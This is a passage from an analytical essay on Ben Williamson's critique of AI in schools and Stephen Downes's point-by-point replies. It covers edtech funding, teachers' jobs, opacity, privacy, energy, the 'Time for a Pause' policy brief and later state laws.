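Some edtech companies also look fragile. Bolibruchova and colleagues report that British companies selling personalised learning attracted £187 million of investment in a year on a turnover of £77 million, and grew more slowly than any other part of the market. They think investors are betting on a shift to AI that hasn't yet appeared in school spending. If the bet fails, the invented school could lose its chatbot while the model provider carries on as before. Williamson was right that schools face a risk,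 but it comes from edtech companies as well as the model providers he warned about.

### Teachers' jobs and workload

Williamson thinks most teachers are safe from replacement, but he says in argument 16 that institutions looking for savings may use AI to replace those in insecure jobs. Downes is "not even remotely concerned". He says that universities in North America already rely on underpaid graduate students, and that cheaper education would help people who can't afford it now. His point about affordability is a good one, but the underpayment of graduate students is a reason to reform their jobs, and is little comfort to those who lose them.

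Private tutors in England are in roughly the position Williamson described. The government says AI tutoring could help up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year (Chantler-Hicks, 2026, *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research*). Human tutors have asked ministers to consult them before introducing AI tools, which they fear will lack human oversight (Kenney, 2026, *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*). But many of the disadvantaged pupils probably don't have a human tutor for AI to replace.

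To save money, one London primary school removed general teaching assistants from its classes of 7- to 11-year-olds for three years, while keeping its special needs staff. That left one adult with 30 children, and the school adopted software that adjusts the work to each pupil. "The only way we can do that is by using technology," the head teacher told Bolibruchova and colleagues. In 2024, 76 per cent of the school's disadvantaged pupils reached the national standard in reading, writing and maths, against 46 per cent nationally. There are no earlier results to compare this with, so the software may have contributed little to it.

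The assistants lost their jobs because of the budget, but the software made the cut easier to tolerate. Williamson calls this "automated austerity schooling", meaning that problems caused by years of tight budgets are treated as ones AI can solve. If the results were due to the software, Downes could fairly cite the same school as proof that a cheaper arrangement can work.

Argument 17 is that the teachers who remain will have to adapt to AI, which will make their work more standardised and more intense. Downes compares this to predicting that cinema would turn actors into projectionists. He says standardisation is a bad model of teaching that schools adopted long ago, and that choosing AI doesn't commit them to it.

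The evidence on workload is mixed. Oak National Academy, a public body that supplies free lesson materials, launched an AI lesson-planning assistant called Aila in 2024. Some users said it saved them about three hours a week, but this figure comes from Oak's own early interviews and similar research, which did not measure the time independently. Oak's chief executive, John Roberts, argues in Schools Week's *AI needs to fit around how teachers work* (2026) that AI should adapt to teachers, the reverse of what Williamson fears. New tools also take time to learn. Bolibruchova and colleagues cite a 2024–25 survey which found that only 29 per cent of teachers in England had received training in generative AI, and schools told the researchers that it was hard to release staff for training. At one special school, leaders often had to go back to individual staff two or three times after a group session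 on new technology.

Standardisation is harder to measure. In the keynote, Williamson borrows the learning designer Philippa Hardman's word "buttonification" for planning a lesson at the push of a button. Thousands of teachers who push the same button may get similar lessons, as teachers who share a textbook already do. The government is paying a consultancy £300,000 to write national standards for how teachers should use AI, according to Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026). This would standardise teachers' work directly, but many teachers may welcome the standards if they keep unsafe products away from pupils.

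### Measurement and judgement

Argument 18 is that AI will automate administrative progressivism, with its stress on measurable results, and will make decisions less transparent. Downes says Williamson contradicts himself by objecting to both measurement and the loss of transparency, because measurement is how schools become accountable.

Williamson can object to measurement and still call for transparency, because managers use measurement to monitor pupils and teachers, whereas transparency would let pupils, teachers and parents see how managers make decisions. Suppose a school uses software to give every pupil a risk score based on attendance, homework and chatbot logs, and offers extra help to those who score above 50. The school is measuring more than it used to, but a mother who asks why her son got no help learns only that he scored 41. She would understand the decision better if the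 school simply helped anyone absent for more than 15 days, even though it would be measuring less.

Schools told Bolibruchova and colleagues that software suppliers quote high user numbers when a contract is up for renewal, but rarely separate quick logins from real use.

Downes also argues that AI can free schools from relying on a few easily counted outcomes, because it can assess many kinds of evidence, including qualitative evidence. This is his better point, since software can now comment on an essay instead of counting correct answers. But more data doesn't guarantee better measures. Selwyn gives the example of a system that measures engagement by how long a student spends watching a video, which will count a student who has fallen asleep as engaged.

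Argument 19 is that teachers hand over judgement when software plans lessons, marks work and decides what each pupil does next. Williamson's keynote draws on Carlo Perrotta's book *Plug and Play Education*. In Perrotta's best case, teachers constantly check automated classifications that may be wrong or biased. In the worst case, so many systems run at once that teachers can no longer exercise judgement.

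Downes answers that people often want to limit teachers' autonomy, for example through laws on punishment. He also remembers a teacher telling his class that Lake Huron was larger than Lake Superior, an error an atlas would have corrected. A chatbot can now correct such errors for a pupil. But unlike an atlas, software can also decide what the class studies next. Legislators debate a law in public before it binds a teacher, whereas a company can change its software's settings without telling anyone. Teachers also need time to overrule the software, and one who uses a marking tool because she has no time to mark 30 essays is unlikely to reread them all.

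### Opacity, responsibility and privacy

Argument 6 is that AI systems are black boxes, so schools and pupils cannot easily challenge them. Williamson asks who is accountable if a chatbot misinforms a pupil with serious consequences. In the invented contract, the school could blame the edtech company, which could blame the model provider.

Downes says that such systems weigh tens of thousands of variables, so there may be no short, true explanation of why one produced a given result, just as there may be none for why rain fell on one farm and not the next. People who insist on an explanation sometimes seem to prefer a wrong one to none. That is a fair warning about the technical side, but unlike a farmer asking about rain, a pupil placed in a lower maths set needs grounds for an appeal.

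Williamson also said that systems can be opaque for proprietary reasons, and Downes doesn't answer this. A company may know which data it used and which tests its product failed, and not tell the school. Downes treats accountability as a separate, legal matter that depends on what people knew or could have known. But that makes the company's records more important, because a court or a parent would need them to find that out.

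He trusts outsiders to find the flaws, since "vigorous community testing" follows the release of any AI system. This is more plausible for a famous model than for a small company's AI history tutor. The EDDS Institute, which audited ten edtech platforms in 2025 and 2026, told a parliamentary committee that when schools adopt technology, safety and accountability are "assumed, but not demonstrated". It wants independent audits of how systems behave in use. Lucas (2026) reports in *Ed tech certification scheme* that England is also preparing a certification scheme for edtech, which may become compulsory.

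Argument 9 is that AI in education often develops without regard to "responsible AI" frameworks, and that many AIED researchers have been complacent about the effects of their work. Benedict du Boulay, a longstanding AIED researcher, had already answered a similar charge made at the field's 2022 conference. He distinguishes "AIED", the academic community, from "aied", all applications of AI in education, including commercial ones. He accepts that critics, including Williamson, have legitimate concerns about surveillance and perhaps poor teaching in the commercial products. But he says academics aren't clearly to blame, and that their society is too small to regulate the market. He cites AIED research on ethics and human rights, but grants that this interest is relatively recent.

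The distinction is useful, but researchers and their ideas move between the two. Du Boulay's own list of the field's advances includes MATHia, a maths tutor that the company Carnegie Learning sells. Papers on ethics also don't show that researchers followed the advice in them. Downes asks for figures on how many researchers are complacent, and guesses that complacency is worse in the boardroom than on the shop floor. Williamson gives no figures in the passage.

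In argument 10, on privacy, Williamson warns that AI encourages schools to collect more data and send it to unknown places while attacks on school systems are increasing. Downes replies that almost none of this is specific to AI, that the insurance industry and the tax authorities also depend on personal data, and that shutting down AI "would resolve nothing". He is right that criminals were stealing school records before chatbots existed. But chatbots add a new kind of record, because besides quiz answers they may store whatever a pupil chooses to tell them, including private matters.

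The law in England makes schools responsible for checking that their suppliers protect data, but Bolibruchova and colleagues found that many staff lack the expertise to assess the clauses on data processing.

### Energy

Argument 21 is that generative AI uses so much energy that schools may want to use it less, especially as today's pupils will live with the environmental damage. Selwyn made the same case in 2024. He cited a 2019 estimate that training one model emitted more than 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, and another estimate that a chat of 20 to 50 prompts used half a litre of water.

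Later measurements are much lower. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.26 millilitres of water. Google left out the energy for training and the water that power stations use, so the comparison with Selwyn's figures is rough. By Google's figure, a school whose 1,000 pupils each sent 20 prompts a day for 190 days would use about 910 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly a third of what a typical British home uses. Long documents, video and AI that works through many steps would use more.

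Downes says the real problem is fossil fuels, and that his impact is minimal if he runs an AI system in Ontario, where by his figure 95 per cent of energy comes from other sources. This argument works for someone who runs the system himself, but a school's chatbot runs wherever the provider has its data centres, and the school seldom has a say in that. Clean electricity also does not remove the mining and toxic waste that Selwyn counts among AI's harms. Still, text chatbots account for a small part of the electricity a school uses, so electricity use is one of the weaker reasons for a school to refuse one.

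## How the essay was used and answered

There are no known readership figures for the essay, and Downes's post is the only known reply that addresses the whole list. It seems to have appeared within a day or so of the essay. Information for Practice, an NYU website, reposted what seems to be the passage on Ananny under the title *The recent critiques of AI in education resonate with Mike Ananny’s call*, without naming Williamson. The National Education Policy Center published a policy brief that Williamson co-wrote and the keynote in which he returned to the idea. Most of what can be traced after February 2024 is Williamson restating his argument and Downes disagreeing with him.

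### Is the problem AI, or how companies sell it?

After answering all 21 arguments, Downes concludes that most of them "have nothing to do with AI" but "reflect fears about commercialism, bad pedagogical models, and bias and prejudice in society". He argues that blaming AI for these problems misrepresents the technology and plays down what governments, companies and everyone else contribute to them. He says it is "probably too much to ask that he [Williamson] cease and desist", but he would like a more nuanced and better informed view.

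The count is about right. Perhaps five of the arguments depend on how AI systems work: those about unexplainable results, made-up facts, weakened thinking, stereotypes in generated text, and energy. Most of the others would apply to any product that companies sold to schools in the same way. The complaint that Williamson plays down the role of companies is odd, though, since three of his arguments are about their finances and their place in schools' systems.

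The best answer available to Williamson is that a public problem concerns a technology as people sell and use it. Pupils use a particular AI product, which their school bought under a particular contract, in particular lessons. Smoke from a factory harms the people downwind even if the factory could make its product without smoke. Williamson therefore only has to show that AI harms pupils under the present arrangement, which includes its commercial setting, and not under every possible one.

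This answer limits what he can conclude, because a school that used an open model on a shared public server would escape part of the criticism. The answer also leaves open whether schools need special rules for AI. If the problem is that companies reuse pupils' data, a law on pupils' data would cover both chatbots and ordinary quiz apps, but a law on AI would miss the quiz apps. Downes doesn't draw this conclusion, but his verdict suggests it.

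### The call for a pause

Williamson, Alex Molnar and Faith Boninger published the peer-reviewed brief *Time for a Pause* on 5 March 2024, 11 days after Downes's reply. Molnar and Boninger work at the University of Colorado Boulder. The brief covers many of the same topics as the essay, including opaque systems, false information, biased predictions and rising fees. Neither text is known to be based on the other. The brief's endnotes show that its authors were already consulting sources in August 2023, about six months before the essay appeared.

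The essay ends with a general call for deliberation and oversight, but in the brief Williamson and his colleagues make specific recommendations. They want school leaders to stop adopting AI until lawmakers have learned about it and put it under effective public control. Until then, they want federal and state governments to forbid schools to adopt it and to stop promoting it as a way to modernise schools. They also recommend that each state create an independent body to review the teaching methods and programming of every digital product before schools use it and periodically afterwards.

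Two further recommendations address the reasons schools might want AI. One is that states ask schools to report less data. The other is that states give teachers more time with each pupil, for instance by capping class sizes, which would reduce the temptation to keep children busy on a screen. Both would be worthwhile even if every chatbot worked perfectly, though they are easy to overlook beside the call for a pause.

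The rule on black boxes is the strictest. If state regulators can't see how a product works, schools could use it only if the regulators had received a good case that it was the only way to achieve a valid purpose and that it improved on existing practice. The invented school's history chatbot would fail, because the school can teach history without it. Even the developers of a language model can't fully explain its answers, so this rule could exclude nearly every chatbot. The pause might never end for such products unless regulators accepted test results in place of an explanation.

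Williamson and colleagues see the matter as urgent because they think schools will be unable to remove AI later without dismantling the systems around it. That claim is too strong. The English primary school that took 12 months to move its records shows that schools can change systems, though the process can be slow and tiresome.

They also give a better example of inevitability than their own remarks about pressure on schools, in which a buyer treats the spread of AI as a reason to buy it. The director of educational technology in Newark, New Jersey, explained the district's adoption of Khanmigo by telling the *New York Times* that it was important to introduce students to AI "because it's not going away". Williamson and colleagues respond with a test from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who argued about 50 years earlier that nobody should introduce a technology without knowing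 that it is both necessary and good. It is reasonable to ask whether a technology is good, but few things in a classroom are strictly necessary, and a school that consistently required necessity would have to give up equipment such as whiteboards.

A complete pause would also have made it harder to learn whether AI helps. The 2026 trials in Sierra Leone, Tennessee and Maryland all needed institutions willing to use it. Williamson and colleagues accept that companies may develop AI in partnership with schools, which could leave room for trials, but their recommendations don't explicitly exempt trials. They are more candid about money. Oversight would need either public ownership or a well-funded regulator, and they ask where the funds would come from but don't answer.

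### "Not a future apocalypse"

The brief also addresses the debate about AI safety. Williamson and colleagues cite a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, which called for a pause in giant AI experiments. They also cite the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published two months later. They see the immediate danger to schools in untested and opaque products becoming part of daily routines, and write that it "is not a future apocalypse as predicted by technology industry leaders".

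They describe the appeals of 2023 as asking for a pause in the use of AI, but the open letter asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Schools could have gone on buying products based on existing models during such a pause.

The word "immediate" limits Williamson and colleagues' claim to what schools should worry about first. They don't argue that an AI catastrophe is impossible, and they offer no evidence about how likely it is. Their claim makes sense as advice to a school board, which can turn down a contract but can do very little about human extinction. People who take that risk seriously could accept everything Williamson and colleagues say about schools. Both groups also worry that people will come to depend on systems they can't inspect or easily remove.

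Williamson and colleagues go further, saying that dramatic predictions, marketing and uncritical reporting have obscured the dangers of today's products. They support this with an opinion article by the technology critic Evgeny Morozov and a statement by Timnit Gebru and other AI researchers, who wrote that the harms are "real and present". These sources show that other critics held the same view, but not that people who worry about catastrophe pay less attention to schools.

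### What lawmakers did instead

American states have mostly told schools to write policies. The Education Commission of the States' *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2026), a summary from April, describes laws in four states:

| State | Year of law | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 2024 | School districts must have a policy on AI |
| Arkansas | 2025 | Public bodies, including school districts, must define authorised uses, and an authorised employee must make any final decision |
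| Illinois | 2025 | The state board of education must publish guidance for schools by 1 July 2026 |
| Ohio | 2025 | The state must write a model policy, and districts must adopt a policy |

These requirements would help with disputes like the American court case in Williamson's keynote, but none of them makes schools wait before buying AI or has a state body approve each product. Arkansas comes closest to addressing his worry about judgement. If software recommends a lower maths set for a pupil there, an employee has to make the decision. But the employee may not know why the software recommended it, and can simply agree.

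The federal government moved away from the brief's advice. In October 2023, President Biden had ordered the Department of Education to produce resources on safe and responsible AI. Williamson and colleagues had already noticed that the accompanying fact sheet described the same task in terms of "AI's potential to transform education". In April 2025, President Trump signed an order that openly promoted AI in schools.

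Williamson and colleagues wrote for Americans, but England has come closer to adopting one of their proposals. The edtech certification scheme that England is preparing could do some of the work of the independent body they proposed, particularly if it becomes compulsory. In January 2025 the Department for Education also published safety expectations for generative AI products, covering, for example, harmful content and pupils' data. The expectations describe for suppliers and schools what a safe product should do, but they don't require official approval before each purchase. The same department is funding the development of AI tutors, which conflicts with the advice to stop promoting AI. An independent certifier would therefore have to be willing to reject products that the government had helped to create.

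### From arguments to keywords

Williamson gave his November 2024 keynote at an event on digital autonomy held by Utrecht University and Kennisnet, a Dutch organisation for technology in schools. The text that the National Education Policy Center reposted replaces the 21 arguments with 12 "critical keywords": speculation, intensification, contextlessness, standardization, outsourcing, bias, pollution, experimentation, infrastructuring, habituation, assetization and non-accountability.

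Most of these keywords rename or combine arguments from the essay. "Pollution", for example, covers false information, and "assetization" covers the fees and data that schools hand over. Energy use and weakened thinking were separate arguments in the essay but have no keyword. Omitting energy use barely weakened the case, since a text chatbot uses so little electricity.

Only the keywords experimentation and habituation lack a clear counterpart in the essay. Williamson uses "experimentation" to mean that companies and governments have tried AI out on schools to see what happens, as if the schools were "petri dishes". Williamson and colleagues had already called students and teachers involuntary test subjects in March. In the keynote he adds governments' own experiments with private firms, which he calls "cyberdelegation", a term the sociologists Marion Fourcade and Jeff Gordon use for handing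 public authority to technology companies. His example is Faculty's work on the English content store. The comparison with experiments is rather generous to those he criticises, because a proper experiment has a comparison group and somebody who measures the results, and most schools that adopted chatbots had neither.

Habituation means getting people to adjust their habits so that a system runs smoothly. Williamson suspects that many courses in "AI literacy" do this, especially when a company such as Google pays for them. He cites the researchers Radhika Gorur and Joyeeta Dey, who call it "making the user friendly". His suspicion is useful because a company that trains teachers has an obvious reason to train them on its own product. But a course can also teach people to distrust a chatbot's answers or to do without it. The PISA results for students who had learned to assess AI's answers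 critically are encouraging, although they don't prove that training caused them.

Downes had answered Williamson's case point by point in February. Turning the arguments into keywords makes that harder, because a reader can only ask whether a keyword is useful, not whether it is true. Williamson presents the keywords as a vocabulary for discussion and invites his listeners to come up with others, which suits an audience that has to make its own decisions. But a word such as "standardization" can make a risk sound like an established fact. His evidence for standardization is mainly that lesson-planning tools now work at the push of a button.

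Williamson ends the keynote by forecasting that schools could become a "School as a Service", supplying users and data to AI companies while outside vendors run more and more of their work. He adapts this idea from an article about universities by Matthew Kirschenbaum and Rita Raley. Because he criticizes speculation under his first keyword, he anticipates the complaint that he is speculating too. He replies that critics need their own forecasts to counter the industry's. That is a fair reason to imagine bad outcomes, but his forecast needs evidence as much as Bill Gates's did.

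Williamson also wrote a narrower piece about AI tutors, which he called "oblongs". According to the summary on downes.ca, he complained that they promise only "a one-to-one transactional model of learning" between a student and a device, but his main point seemed to be that they won't succeed. The Khanmigo trial in Tennessee fits both points fairly well, but the teacher-led lessons in Sierra Leone fit neither.

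### A matter of concern

On 19 January 2026, Downes's newsletter OLDaily (2026) listed another post by Williamson, "Constructing AI in education". The post is about how people shape what others take AI to be by the way they talk about it. Williamson sorts these people into groups, including government agencies, education leaders, AI evangelists and people who want to abolish AI. He places himself among those who treat AI in education as a "public problem" or "matter of concern".

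Downes (2026) called this "a pretty good" classification but thought it generalised too much about AI. This post prompted his complaint about a false dilemma between worrying AI and good AI. Yet his view on who should control the technology is similar to Williamson's. In the same issue of OLDaily, he agreed with a programmer who wrote that AI is "far too important to be in the hands of a few companies".

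Part of the disagreement may come from the word "concern". The French sociologist Bruno Latour used "matters of concern" in 2004 to mean facts considered together with the people, institutions and interests that produce and sustain them. In that sense a vaccine is a matter of concern, even to someone who thinks it entirely good. If Williamson was borrowing from Latour, as seems likely, he was not saying that AI is merely worrying, and the dilemma disappears. But a reader who doesn't know Latour will naturally read "concern" as "worry".

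The editorial *Critiquing AI in education* (2025), which the journal *Postdigital Science and Education* accepted in November 2025, applies the same idea from Latour to the question of what criticism of AI achieves. It doesn't mention Williamson, but its questions apply to him. The author is probably Jeremy Knox, whose department and college match those in Oxford's record of the article. According to his University of Oxford profile, Knox once helped to direct the Edinburgh research centre where Williamson works.

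*Critiquing AI in Education* begins by observing that AI in education seems more inevitable than ever, even though newspapers now report widely on AI's effects on the environment, labour and children's safety. One explanation it gives is that institutions have learned to absorb criticism by promising "responsible" use and carrying on. For example, a group of elite universities joined a 50-million-dollar partnership with OpenAI whose stated aims include preparing students to shape AI's future. This is a problem for Williamson's call for deliberation, because a school can hold a meeting, publish some principles and then buy what it had already planned to buy. The brief's recommendations are less open to this, since a prohibition or an independent approval body can stop a purchase.

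Latour wanted critics to add to people's understanding of a thing instead of debunking it. The editorial doubts that this advice can simply be applied to AI, because the science is so hard to separate from the business, and calls AI perhaps "a commercial product all the way down". That description supports Williamson's best answer to Downes, but it is too strong for systems that anyone can download and run.

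The editorial's second criticism is that critics who keep pointing out problems with AI may end up helping people who want to remove technology from schools and bring back a more traditional kind of education. It gives the example of a speech in which Sophie Winkleman, a campaigner against screens, praised a Cambridge school for its "classical intellect" and "Christian heritage". This criticism applies more to *Time for a Pause* than to the essay, because the brief calls for a prohibition. But agreeing with traditionalists about one measure doesn't commit anyone to their idea of a good school, and the brief's recommendations on class sizes and reporting come from quite different worries.

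The editorial calls on critics to examine education itself as closely as they examine AI. It argues that chatbots have spread easily because they suit schools and universities that already value convenience and automation. Downes also says that many of the faults are older than AI, but he concludes that people should stop blaming the technology, whereas the editorial's argument leads to more criticism of schools. Williamson partly shares the editorial's view, since he argues that AI strengthens tendencies schools already have. Targets, tight budgets and classes of 30 children would remain even if a school cancelled its chatbot contract.
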